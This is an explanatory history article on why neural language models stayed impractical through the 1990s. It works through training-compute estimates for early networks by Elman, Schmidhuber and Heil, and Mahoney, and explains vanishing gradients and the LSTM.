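# Neural language models: why they were out of reach in the 1990s and what made them practical

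## What a neural language model is and how its training cost is counted

A neural language model is an artificial neural network trained to predict the next word or character of a text from the preceding text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on very large models of this kind. Researchers had published networks that predicted text by the early 1990s, but for roughly twenty years afterwards most practical systems used the simpler method of counting how often short sequences of words occurred. Explaining this delay requires specifying exactly what such a network computes and measuring how much computation its training takes.

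### Predicting the next word

A language model, neural or not, gives a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Those probabilities are enough to score a whole sentence, because the chain rule of probability splits the sentence into a series of next-word predictions:

P(the cat sat down) = P(the) × P(cat | the) × P(sat | the cat) × P(down | the cat sat)

The bar means "given". Suppose a model assigns these four steps the probabilities 1/10, 1/50, 1/4 and 1/5. The sentence then has probability 1/10,000.

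A text's probability falls as it gets longer, so researchers compare models by an average per word. The usual measure is perplexity, the geometric mean of the inverse probabilities of the words. In this example it is the fourth root of 10 × 50 × 4 × 5, which is 10. This means that, on average, the model did as well as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words at each step. A lower perplexity is better. A model that gave equal probability to every word in a 17,000-word vocabulary would have a perplexity of 17,000. Perplexities are comparable only between models that are tested on the same text and predict the same kind of token. A token is the unit a model predicts, which may be a character, a word or a piece of a word.

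The simplest way to get such probabilities is to count word sequences. An n-gram model assumes that the next word depends only on the previous n − 1 words. In a trigram model, the common three-word version, if "the cat" occurs 200 times in a corpus and "sat" follows it 50 times, "sat" gets a probability of 1/4 after "the cat". The model is trained in one pass through the text and predicts by looking up a few numbers.

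Most possible word sequences never occur in the corpus. A vocabulary of 17,000 words allows about 5 trillion different triples, and a corpus of a few million words can contain at most a few million of them. A raw count gives every other triple a probability of zero, which is wrong and makes the perplexity infinite as soon as one appears. Practical n-gram models therefore use smoothing methods, which fall back on shorter sequences when the long one is missing. The problem grows quickly with longer contexts. A full table for ten-word sequences over a vocabulary of 100,000 words would need about 10⁵⁰ entries.

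*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003), which described the first large neural language model, pointed out a second weakness of n-gram models. If the corpus contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom", a good model should give a higher probability to "A dog was running in a room", because the words play matching roles. An n-gram model cannot do this because its table of counts treats "cat" and "dog" as no more alike than "cat" and "although". The two sentences share only the word "in" and no pair of neighbouring words, so counts from the first add almost nothing to the estimate for the second.

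### What the network computes

A neural network replaces the table with a formula that has many adjustable numbers, called weights. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the formula works in three stages.

The first layer turns words into numbers. Each word in the vocabulary has its own list of, say, 50 numbers, called its word vector or embedding, and the network looks up the vectors of the last few words and joins them end to end. Each unit in the next layer, the hidden layer, multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a curve that squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The output layer combines the hidden units' values, again by weighted sums, into one score for every word in the vocabulary.

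Scores can be any number, so the network needs a last step, the softmax, to turn them into probabilities:

P(word i) = exp(score of i) ÷ (sum of exp(score) over all words in the vocabulary)

With a three-word vocabulary and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to one. Because the sum includes every word in the vocabulary, the network must score all of them to find the probability of any one, which an n-gram model never has to do.

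The weights and word vectors start out random. In each training step, the network predicts the next word in a stretch of text, and the training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next word. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that would have made that word more probable. This method is called gradient descent. (Bengio and colleagues wrote it as ascent because they were maximising a probability.) Backpropagation finds the direction by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the network. The error signal at the output layer is the difference between each word's predicted probability and its target, which is 1 for the true word and 0 for every other word. Backpropagation uses this signal to calculate how the layer's weights should change, then passes a signal to the layer below, and so on down to the word vectors. One complete pass through the corpus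 is an epoch, and training may take many.

Through this procedure, the network learns to treat "cat" and "dog" similarly without being given any information about animals. Words that occur in similar contexts receive similar corrections, so their vectors move closer together. Because the formula is smooth, nearby vectors give similar probabilities, and training on a sentence about a cat also raises the probability of similar sentences about dogs, rooms and running.

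The network just described still has a fixed window of a few words. A recurrent network instead reads one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes at each step from the new word and the previous state, using the same weights every time. In principle, the state can carry information from any distance back. Training requires backpropagation through all those steps, and the gradient tends to shrink along the way, a problem called the vanishing gradient.

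### Six operations per weight

These networks mostly multiply inputs by weights and add the results, so the amount of computation is easy to estimate. The unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication.

Take one weight in one layer and follow a single token through it. On the forward pass the network multiplies the weight by its input and adds the product to a running sum: 2 FLOP. The backward pass has two jobs. It must find how the error depends on this weight, which takes another multiplication and addition, and how the error depends on the layer's input, so that the layer below can learn too, which takes one more of each. That is 4 FLOP, and 6 in all. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, gets the same figure by counting the three matrix products involved. So:

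training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens in the corpus × epochs

We can apply the rule to a small network of the kind described above, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, word vectors of 50 numbers, a window of four words and 100 hidden units.

| Part of the network | Weights | Forward FLOP per token | Backward FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-vector table (10,000 × 50) | 500,000 | 0 | close to 0 |
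| Hidden layer (200 inputs × 100 units) | 20,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 |
| Output layer (100 units × 10,000 words) | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Total | 1,520,000 | 2,040,000 | 4,080,000 |

Training on each token takes about 6.1 million FLOP. Ten epochs over a corpus of one million words process ten million tokens, so the full training run takes about 6.1 × 10¹³ FLOP. The output layer accounts for 98% of that compute.

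The most common way to misuse the rule is to count weights that require no arithmetic. As the table shows, a third of the weights are in the word vectors, which require no arithmetic on the forward pass because the network only looks up four of them. Multiplying 6 by all 1.52 million weights would therefore overstate the number of operations by half. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, counts zero operations for a word-vector layer for this reason.

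The opposite mistake is to leave out the weights that score output words, and it matters more in a small model. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) counts 6 FLOP per weight per token but leaves out all weights tied to the vocabulary, including those that score output words. For one large model it discusses, with 48 layers and vectors of 1,600 numbers, this omits about 5% of the arithmetic. For the small network above, it would leave only 20,000 weights and make the estimated cost fifty times too low. Every neural language model of the 1990s was small, and *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that omitting these terms biases estimates for small models.

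Sparse inputs cause a similar error. Many early networks had no word vectors and represented a word or character as a long row of zeros with a single 1. If four such words from a 10,000-word vocabulary feed directly into 100 hidden units, the first layer has 4 million weights, but only 400 of them are multiplied by a nonzero input. A program that skips the zeros does a tiny fraction of the work the rule predicts for this layer, while other programs do all the multiplications. Either way, the program needs closer to 4 operations than 6 for each weight it processes in the first layer, because there is no layer below to pass gradients to.

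Training compute also depends on how often the weights are updated. Modern training adds up the corrections from thousands of tokens before each update, so the updates themselves add a negligible amount of compute. Bengio and colleagues, like most people before them, updated the weights after every example. Epoch AI calculates that this can raise the compute for the backward pass from two to three times that of the forward pass, and the total from 6 to 8 FLOP per weight.

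Today's models add two exceptions. The transformer, the design that nearly all of them use, compares each token with the earlier ones in its context, and this work uses no weights. How To Scale Your Model puts it at T/8D of the rest, where T is the context length and D the vector length, so with vectors of 8,000 numbers the two are equal only at around 64,000 tokens. A larger discrepancy arises in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many parallel blocks. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 501.3 billion weights, only 23.4 billion of them active for any one token. Training it on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, counting only the active weights. Counting all the weights would give a figure 21 times as large.

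The rule is still useful here. It is accurate to within a few tens of percent if one counts only the weights used in multiplications, and the amounts of training computation in this history differ by many powers of ten.

### Compute, speed and time

Training compute is an amount of work, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Speed is the rate at which a machine does that work, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Dividing training compute by speed gives the length of the run. FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse, as are units such as the petaflop/s-day, which looks like a speed but is the amount of work done at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Some researchers also count a multiplication and its addition as one operation, which halves every figure.

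Training the small network above takes 6.1 × 10¹³ FLOP, regardless of the computer's speed. A computer that sustained ten million FLOP/s would need 71 days, and one a hundred times faster would need 17 hours.

Sustained speed is lower than the peak speed that manufacturers advertise, which is the rate a chip would reach if its arithmetic units never waited. In practice, units wait for numbers to arrive from memory or for other chips to send results, and some sit idle when the work does not divide evenly among them. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. It equals the number of tokens processed per second times the FLOP required per token, divided by the peak speed. Epoch AI suggests assuming 30% utilisation for large language models when no better estimate is available.

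Chips can fall short of their advertised speed even on simple jobs. *LLMQ* (2025), which describes a training program for cheaper graphics cards, reports that an Nvidia L40S reached 270 trillion FLOP/s, against an advertised 362 trillion, on a single large matrix multiplication, about as favourable a task as exists. (Two other cards slightly exceeded their official peaks, so the official figures are only approximate.) A full training run uses a smaller share of peak speed. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 380 to 430 trillion FLOP/s per chip for Meta's largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 chips, or 38% to 43% of peak. With 16,384 chips running at 400 trillion FLOP/s each without interruptions, the planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 67 days, compared with 27 or 28 at peak speed.

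Reflection AI achieved 21% utilisation once its run was going smoothly, and 18% on average because the machines took time to get back up to speed after each restart. This was about half of Meta's utilisation, but Reflection's chips have a much higher peak speed, so at 21% each chip still ran at about 470 trillion FLOP/s.

The same run can be used to check the counting method. Reflection used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days, each with a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and spent 77% of that time on work that ended up in the final model. Multiplying these by the 18% average utilisation gives 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, within 9% of the figure calculated from weights and tokens. Older papers often report a network's size but not the machine it was trained on, or the reverse, but one of the two methods can usually be applied.

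Low utilisation also limits how much a modern chip could speed up the training of an old network. A network as small as the one in the example, changing its weights after every word, would leave most of the chip idle, so training would take longer than the 0.15 seconds the arithmetic would need at 400 trillion FLOP/s.

Gundersen, in *A History of Large Language Models*, sees no real conceptual difference between the 2003 network of Bengio and colleagues and the largest current models. Both learn by predicting the next word, with gradients from backpropagation, which had been widely known since a 1986 paper by Rumelhart and colleagues. In their 2003 paper, Bengio and colleagues credited Hinton (1986) and Elman (1990) with the idea of learned vectors for symbols, Miikkulainen and Dyer (1991) with using neural networks for language, and Schmidhuber (1996) with predicting the next character in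 order to compress text. The main ideas were in print by about 1990, but by Gundersen's account n-gram models were still the state of the art in practice around 2010.

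## 1986 to 1999: the first networks that predicted text and the machines they ran on

The first networks to apply these ideas to language had between a few hundred and about 200,000 weights, and most learned from artificial or simplified sentences. The largest, a text compressor from 1994, learned from ordinary newspaper articles and seems to have taken three days to train.

### Learned vectors and artificial sentences

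In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network to name a person's relative, given the person and the relationship. *Family trees / kinship task*, a chapter of an online book, describes the data as two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, each with 12 people and 12 types of relationship, such as father, aunt and niece. The input contained no information about anyone's nationality, generation or branch of the family, but units inside the trained network came to represent all three.

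The network had five layers. According to the notes in Fermat's Library's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, it needed the middle ones because memorised pairings led to the wrong relative in test questions, where the right answer was someone the network had never seen paired with the person in the question. It had to find features that people shared. A neural language model has the same advantage when it treats "cat" and "dog" alike, but Hinton's network handled only 24 people and 12 relationships and did not read text.

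Miikkulainen and Dyer (1991) built several networks that shared one list of word vectors. Backpropagation adjusted these vectors as the networks learned to paraphrase short stories based on stock situations.

In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a simple recurrent network, which kept its hidden state in a set of context units, to make predictions. In one experiment, the network predicted the next letter in a stream of words run together without spaces. Its error tended to fall during a word and rise at the start of the next, so the error alone roughly indicated the word boundaries.

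In another experiment, the network predicted the next word. *Tracing Back to the Origins* (2023), a blog post about Elman's paper, reports that a program generated 10,000 sentences of two or three words, 27,534 words in all, and that the network had 31 inputs, 150 hidden units and 31 outputs. Each word had an arbitrary 31-bit code that did not show which words were alike. After training, Elman grouped the words by the hidden-layer patterns they produced. Nouns separated from verbs, and animate nouns from inanimate ones, although the network's only information about the words was their order.

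Researchers were already using the design before this paper appeared. In *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988) trained one of Elman's networks on strings of symbols from a small artificial grammar and found that it could learn to recognise the grammar's strings perfectly.

Longer sentences were harder. In a follow-up in 1991, Elman used sentences with embedded clauses, such as "boys who mary chases feed cats". This network had layers of 26, 10, 70, 10 and 26 units, with about 6,800 weights including the context connections. The first layer of 10 units compressed the 26-number code for a word into 10 learned numbers, which were effectively a word vector. Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, reported that training on complex sentences failed when the network had its full capacity from the start,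 but succeeded when he limited its memory at first and extended it gradually. The obstacle seems to have been the training method, as with vanishing gradients, rather than the length of a run.

Experiments were still on this scale in 1998. For *Natural Language Learning by Recurrent Neural Networks*, Towsey, Diederich and colleagues took a reading book for first-year primary pupils and removed every sentence with an embedded clause or more than eight words, which left 106 sentences. They replaced each word with one of ten categories, such as noun, verb or sentence boundary, and trained networks to predict the next category. An Elman network with 9 hidden units predicted 72% of the training text correctly after 100,000 epochs. When they held out one sentence at a time and trained on the rest, the best score on the held-out sentences was 63%.

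Towsey and colleagues compared their networks with n-gram counts. On the full text, counts of two, three, four and five categories predicted 48%, 62%, 72% and 76% correctly, so the network had learned about as much as a 4-gram table. In another test, with 80 sentences for training and 26 for testing, bigram counts scored 45% and trigram counts 17%. The network with 9 hidden units scored 64%, and the best network, with 42, scored 68%.

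This comparison makes the network look better than it was. Nouns made up 30% of the text, so a program that always guessed "noun" would probably have beaten the trigram counts. A score that low suggests that Towsey and colleagues used raw counts without smoothing, which made the bigram the stronger baseline. The network still beat the bigram by about 20 percentage points, but the test had only 158 predictions, the networks predicted ten categories instead of thousands of words, and some test sentences had the same category sequences as training sentences.

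### A neural text compressor

For their 1994 paper *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, Schmidhuber and Heil trained a larger network on ordinary text. They used 40 articles from the newspaper *Münchner Merkur*, each 10,000 to 20,000 characters long. They wanted to compress files, and a compressor of this kind depends mainly on a language model's predictions. A method called arithmetic coding can store each character in about log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the model gave it beforehand. A character with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/80 takes 6.3. The receiver can decode the file by running an identical copy of the model, which produces the same probabilities.

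The network predicted the next character from the last five. The alphabet had 80 characters, and each of the five entered the network as a row of 79 zeros and a single 1, which made 400 inputs. These fed 430 hidden units, which fed 80 outputs, one for each possible next character. Schmidhuber and Heil trained the outputs to minimise the squared difference from the correct answer, encoded the same way. Minimising this error pushes the outputs towards the average of all the correct answers that follow the same five characters, and that average is the set of probabilities the compressor needs. When compressing, they divided each output by the sum of all 80 to make the total one, rather than using a softmax.

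They preferred a network to a table because the network was much smaller. A full table of six-character sequences would need 80⁶ entries, or about 262 billion, while the network had 206,400 weights. They also hoped the network would give sensible probabilities after sequences it had never seen.

After 25 sweeps through the training articles, the network compressed new articles from the same newspaper by a factor of 2.72, compared with 2.29 for the standard Unix program gzip at its strongest setting. A ratio of 2.72 corresponds to 2.94 bits per character, or a perplexity of about 7.7 on an alphabet of 80 characters. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) cites a much higher ratio, about 12, for English text compressed with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights. That result is for different text and doesn't count the size of the model.

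The comparison with gzip favoured the network in two ways. The network had already trained on about 600,000 characters from the same newspaper, while gzip starts each file with no information about German. Schmidhuber and Heil also left the weights out of the compressed file sizes because they treated them as part of the program. At four bytes each, the weights would take up about 826,000 bytes, more than the whole training text. On ten articles from a different newspaper, the *Frankenpost*, the network's compression ratio with the same coding method dropped to 2.20, against 2.03 for gzip, and the network's lead shrank from 19% to 8%.

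More importantly, Schmidhuber and Heil tested the network only against the standard Unix compression programs. One of these, gzip, replaces repeated strings with pointers to earlier copies and does not use n-gram probabilities. They listed a comparison with other kinds of predictors as future work, so their results do not show whether the network predicted characters better than an n-gram model would have.

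### What the training run cost

In *Sequential neural text compression*, the journal version of the work, Schmidhuber and Heil (1996) wrote that their method's main disadvantage was its speed, about a thousand times slower than standard methods. In 1994, they had written that their computing environment "prohibits extensive experimental evaluations", though they had not tried to speed up the code.

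The training set had about 600,000 characters, so 25 sweeps took about 15 million training steps. At six operations per weight per step, the network's 206,400 weights would require about 1.9 × 10¹³ FLOP in total. The first layer needed closer to four operations per weight, and a program could have reduced the total further by skipping the 395 of 400 inputs that were zero at each step.

| Part of the network | Weights | FLOP per character, all inputs | FLOP per character, zeros skipped |
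|---|---|---|---|
| First layer (400 inputs × 430 units) | 172,000 | 688,000 | 8,600 |
| Output layer (430 units × 80 characters) | 34,400 | 206,400 | 206,400 |
| Total | 206,400 | 894,400 | 215,000 |
| Full run of 15 million characters | | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 3.2 × 10¹² |

The 1994 paper does not include the machine or the training time. Both come from Matthew Mahoney of the Florida Institute of Technology, who later built a faster network for the same purpose. His two accounts disagree. In *Fast Text Compression with Neural Networks* (2000), he wrote that training on a file of 10,000 to 20,000 characters took days on an HP 700, a Hewlett-Packard workstation. In his slides of the same title, the figure is three days for 600 KB of text.

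The slides fit the experiment better. One article is 10,000 to 20,000 characters long, and 40 articles make up about 600 KB. The paper probably gives the length of one article as the length of the whole training set. If its figure were correct, the workstation would have run about forty times more slowly than the slides imply.

Three days is 259,200 seconds, so the workstation sustained about 12 million FLOP/s if the program skipped the zeros. If it did all the multiplications, it sustained 50 to 70 million, depending on whether one counts four or six operations per weight in the first layer. "HP 700" was the name of a whole series, and Mahoney does not give the model, so the name alone does not show which figure is right. In either case, compressing an article would have taken one and a half to two minutes. Decompressing it would have taken just as long, because the receiver has to repeat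 every prediction.

These figures show why Schmidhuber and Heil could not do many experiments. They expected a longer window to improve the results, but also to make the number of weights grow with the square of the window's length. With ten characters and twice as many hidden units, training would have taken about ten days instead of three. More text would have been a bigger problem. Mahoney mentions a statistical language model from 1996 that used a corpus of 38 million words from the *Wall Street Journal*. At 5.5 characters per word, 25 sweeps through that corpus would have taken the workstation almost three years, even with the small five-character network.

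### Serial computers and neural-network chips

In 1990, Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr wrote that most neural network research relied on simulating the networks on serial computers, and that limited speed kept the networks relatively small. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* quotes this passage.

A serial computer carries out its instructions one after another. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, explains that this was especially unsuitable for neural networks because of the "von Neumann bottleneck", the single channel through which all data must pass between memory and processor. A network does only a few operations with each weight at each step, so the processor must constantly fetch new numbers from memory. The multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another, so a machine with enough arithmetic units could do all 172,000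 in Schmidhuber and Heil's first layer at the same time. Today's chips do many such multiplications in parallel. The Nvidia H100's peak speed, which MIT FutureTech gives as 990 trillion FLOP/s, is at least 14 million times the speed the workstation reached in practice.

Schmidhuber and Heil recommended special neural-network hardware for their method, especially for a version that would keep learning while it compressed a file. They pointed out that many commercial compression products already used dedicated chips. Neural-network hardware did exist, and Hooker's examples include an analog chip from 1991 and a later design called HiPNeT-1. An analog chip represents numbers as physical quantities, such as electric currents, and can add them by joining wires.

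By Hooker's account, these chips were promising but short-lived, mainly because custom silicon made each round of improvement too expensive and there was no consumer market to spread the cost. Ordinary processors, meanwhile, improved so steadily that the next generation could wipe out the advantage of a special design. Large parallel computers had similar financial problems. Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran out. Japan's fifth-generation computer project, also publicly funded, concentrated on logic programming, a different kind of AI.

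Software also made it harder to try out an idea. Hooker notes that the main AI languages until the mid-1990s, Lisp and Prolog, were awkward for neural networks, so most researchers wrote their own programs in lower-level languages such as C++.

Widrow and Lehr's explanation fits the text compressor well, but not all the small networks of the period. One pass through Elman's 27,534 words took about 4 billion FLOP, or about five minutes at 12 million FLOP/s. At that speed, all 100,000 epochs of training for Towsey and colleagues' 261-weight network would have taken less than two hours. Elman may have had a slower machine, but even at a tenth of the speed a pass would have taken under an hour. These researchers were studying how a network learns grammar, and simple sentences made it easier to see what the network had learned. Towsey and colleagues planned to move gradually to harder schoolbooks.

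### Mahoney's fast network

Mahoney made neural prediction practical on an ordinary PC by greatly reducing the number of operations. His network had about 4 million inputs, a single output and no hidden layer. Each input stood for a context, such as "the last three characters were HAN", and only five were active at a time, one for each context length from one to five characters. There are about 10¹² possible five-character contexts, too many to give each its own input. The program therefore assigned contexts to inputs with a hash function, a formula that maps a large set of items onto a smaller one, so some contexts shared an input.

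The network predicted the file one bit at a time. An active input has a value of 1 and all the others are 0, so the program only had to add up five weights and turn the sum into the probability that the next bit was a 1:

P(1) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄ + w₅)))

If the weights add up to 2, the probability that the next bit is a 1 is 0.88. If the bit is a 1, the error is 0.12, and the program raises the five weights in proportion to the error and leaves the other 4 million unchanged. A character has eight bits, so the program makes eight predictions per character, and the contexts include the earlier bits of the current character.

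Mahoney also reduced training to a single pass. Suppose a context has been followed N₁ times by a 1 and N₀ times by a 0. If this context were the only active input, the best weight would be ln(N₁/N₀), and seeing another 1 should raise it by about 1/N₁. The program stored both counts with every weight and used them to set the size of each correction, so it learned quickly from a new context and made smaller changes once the context was familiar. A minimum step size gave extra influence to recent text, since a word that has just appeared in a document is likely to appear again.

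Mahoney's network made 40 weight adjustments for each character of text, while Schmidhuber and Heil's needed up to 5.2 million, counting all 25 sweeps. In his slides, Mahoney divides the reduction into a factor of 5 for training only one layer, 25 for the single pass, 16 for predicting bits and 80 for the few active inputs, which multiply to 160,000. The difference in running time was smaller, a factor of roughly 2,500. At the speed Mahoney measured on a PC with a 100 MHz Intel 80486 processor and 64 MB of memory, 600 KB would take about 100 seconds, compared with three days. The machines were different, and the new program probably spent much of its time looking up weights scattered across a 16 MB table, which a count of arithmetic operations does not include.

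Mahoney also made the comparison that Schmidhuber and Heil had left for later. He tested the network on *Alice in Wonderland* and *Far from the Madding Crowd* against boa and rkive, which used n-gram counts and were among the best text compressors of the time.

| Program | Method | *Alice*, bits per character | *Alice*, seconds to compress | *Madding Crowd*, bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
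| gzip | Repeated strings | 2.848 | 7 | 3.250 |
| Mahoney's network | Neural network | 2.129 | 26 | 2.283 |
| boa | n-gram counts | 2.061 | 33 | 2.204 |
| rkive | n-gram counts | 2.055 | 134 | 2.120 |

The network easily beat gzip and came within 4% of the best n-gram program on *Alice*, the text on which Mahoney had tuned its settings. On *Madding Crowd*, where he did no further tuning, the gap was 8%. The network was also fast enough to use. On the Calgary corpus, a standard set of 14 text and binary files, it took 537 seconds, compared with 720 for the n-gram program boa, but it compressed less well, reaching 2.142 bits per character to boa's 1.904.

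Removing the hidden layer had also removed the main reason for using a neural network on language. Each context had its own weight, except where the hash function accidentally gave two contexts the same one, so what the network learned about the text after "cat" did not help it predict the text after "dog". It used much the same information as an n-gram model and differed mainly in how it combined the evidence from contexts of different lengths. In a smaller version with four contexts, the trained weights did better on *Alice* (2.301 bits per character) than an average of the four probabilities (3.123).

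In *Neural Network Compression FAQ*, Mahoney (2000) acknowledged that the program was strictly a character model. He had chosen a neural network so that he could later add other kinds of knowledge about language. In a follow-up the same year, *Improving Neural Network Text Compression with Word-Oriented Contexts*, he added contexts made of whole words.

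## The 1990s: weak training signals, small corpora and a cheap rival

In recurrent networks, the training signal usually faded within a few steps, so they rarely learned to use a word from much earlier in the text. A faster workstation would have shortened Schmidhuber and Heil's three-day run, but slow hardware does not seem to be why Elman's network failed to learn complex sentences. Neural networks of every kind also had to compete with n-gram models, which took little computation to train and improved as more text became available in electronic form.

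### How the training signal fades

Backpropagation treats each time step of a recurrent network as another layer. If a word at step 1 matters for a prediction at step 51, the error signal has to travel back through 50 steps, and the chain rule multiplies it by some factor at each one. In a network with a single unit, the state is

state(t) = f(w × state(t − 1) + input(t))

where w is the recurrent weight and f is the curve that squeezes the sum into a fixed range. Differentiating gives the factor for one step, which is w times the slope of the curve at that step. After k steps, the original signal has become

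signal × (w × slope₁) × (w × slope₂) × … × (w × slopeₖ)

If every factor is 0.9, about 0.5% of the signal remains after 50 steps (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). If every factor is 1.1, the signal grows about 14,000-fold after 100 steps, and the weights swing wildly instead of settling. Over long distances, only factors very close to 1 leave a usable signal.

Ordinary training does nothing to keep them there. In *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient*, Hochreiter (1998) analyzed the logistic curve, which squeezes values into the range 0 to 1 and has a slope of at most 1/4. Any weight between −4 and 4 therefore gives a factor smaller than 1. With a weight of 1, a reasonable starting value, less than a millionth of the signal remains after ten steps.

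Neither a larger weight nor a higher learning rate solves the problem. A larger weight pushes the unit towards the flat ends of the curve, where the slope is almost zero, so the product can shrink even faster. A higher learning rate enlarges the corrections from recent and distant inputs by the same factor, so the recent ones still dominate.

Hochreiter showed that the signal can still shrink in a network with many units, where it travels back along many paths whose contributions add up. In a network with n logistic units whose largest weight has size m, the total signal after k steps is at most n × (nm/4)ᵏ times its original size. With 100 units and a largest weight of 0.02, at most about 0.01% of the signal remains after 20 steps. He first analysed the problem in his 1991 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich.

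### Storing a bit

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994), in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult*, linked the fading signal to how a network stores information. They wanted a network that could store information for any length of time, protect it from irrelevant inputs, and learn to do both in a reasonable time. They proved that, under fairly general assumptions, storing and protecting information this way conflicts with learning to do so in a reasonable time.

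A single unit shows why. Suppose it applies tanh, which squeezes values into the range from −1 to 1, and has a recurrent weight of 1.25. With no input, its output settles at about 0.71 or −0.71. It can therefore store one bit as a sign, and small disturbances die away. But the slope of tanh at an output of x is 1 − x², so at either resting point, each step back in time multiplies the training signal by 1.25 × (1 − 0.71²), or about 0.62. After 20 steps, about 0.007% of the signal is left.

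A weight of 2 makes the memory more secure, because flipping the sign takes a larger input, but it reduces the factor to 0.17. Near an output of zero, the factor for the first unit is 1.25, so the signal does not fade, but noise grows at the same rate and can push the unit towards either resting point. A factor well below 1 makes old noise harmless, but it also leaves gradient descent with almost no signal from old information.

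The general proof covers networks that store information in stable states of this kind, and it holds for any measure of error. Bengio, Simard and Frasconi left open whether a network with chaotic dynamics could avoid the conflict. They also noted that the same fading may occur in deep networks without recurrence, since a recurrent network unrolled over time is a deep network whose layers share weights.

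Their first experiment was a very simple test of memory. A single tanh unit had to take the right sign during the first three steps and keep it through random noise until step 20. Backpropagation could adjust the unit's weight and its first few inputs. Training rarely converged when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. When the noise and starting weight were held at moderate values, convergence became extremely difficult as the sequences grew longer.

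They then compared standard backpropagation with five alternatives on three small problems, using networks with at most 25 adjustable numbers. Simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result to avoid getting stuck, did well on all three problems but took about ten times as long as the other methods. A version with on–off units and a specially designed error signal also did reasonably well and was much faster. Standard backpropagation and two variants that adjusted the size of each correction got worse as the sequences became longer.

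The test problems were too small to show that these alternatives would work for language. Hochreiter noted that search methods without gradients, even random guessing, can work well when a network has few weights and doesn't need precise values for them. A model of English has far too many weights for these methods to work well.

Training on short sequences first was more practical. On two of the problems, it quickly brought the network to the right region, and Elman had similar success when he limited his network's memory at first. Text contains many short dependencies, so recurrent networks could still learn from it despite the theorem. Gradient descent would learn these first and have increasing difficulty with longer ones.

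### A memory cell with gates

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, changed the network so that one path through time had a factor of exactly 1. The design, known as the LSTM, contains memory cells whose contents change by addition:

cell(t) = cell(t − 1) + input gate(t) × new value(t)

output(t) = output gate(t) × squeezed value of cell(t)

At each step, the network calculates a possible new value from the current input and its previous outputs. It also calculates two numbers between 0 and 1, called gates, using separate learned weights for each. The input gate determines how much of the new value the network adds to the cell. The output gate determines how much of the cell's contents the rest of the network receives.

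In the sentence "The keys that the man left on the table are wet", a trained network could open the input gate at "keys" and add 1 to a cell that records a plural subject. It would then keep the input gate near 0, so that "man" and "table" did not change the cell, and open the output gate when it had to predict the verb.

During training, an error at the verb enters the cell and moves back through it. Since the cell's old value appears in the sum with a weight of 1, the factor for each step is 1, and 1 multiplied by itself any number of times is still 1. The signal reaches "keys" at full strength and can adjust the weights that control what the network stores there. (The cell also influences later steps indirectly, through the gates, but the 1997 training method ignored those routes.)

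The addition alone would not have been enough. Hochreiter mentions an earlier unit that added its input to its old value, but later, unrelated inputs could disturb the stored value. The gates in an LSTM protect the cell from such inputs. They need extra weights, but the computation per weight at each step does not grow with the length of the sequence.

Hochreiter compared the LSTM with older methods on sequences that began with either x or y, continued with a fixed series of other symbols, and ended by repeating the first symbol. The network had to predict each next symbol, so it was a tiny language model that had to remember only the first symbol. One of the older methods, real-time recurrent learning, calculates the gradient as it moves forward through the sequence.

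| Method | Steps to remember | Weights | Successful trials | Training sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time recurrent learning | 4 | 36 | 78% | 1,043,000 |
| Real-time recurrent learning | 10 | 144 | 0% | stopped after 5,000,000 |
| Backpropagation through time | 100 | 10,404 | 0% | stopped after 5,000,000 |
| Neural sequence chunker | 100 | 10,506 | 33% | 32,400 |
| LSTM | 100 | 10,504 | 100% | 5,040 |

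Unlike the neural sequence chunker, an earlier hierarchical system by Schmidhuber, the LSTM does not depend on the stretch between the first and last symbols being predictable. At six operations per weight per step, its successful run took about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. That would have taken about 45 minutes at 12 million FLOP/s, the lower estimate for Schmidhuber and Heil's workstation. The failed runs with ordinary backpropagation would have taken about a month each at that speed.

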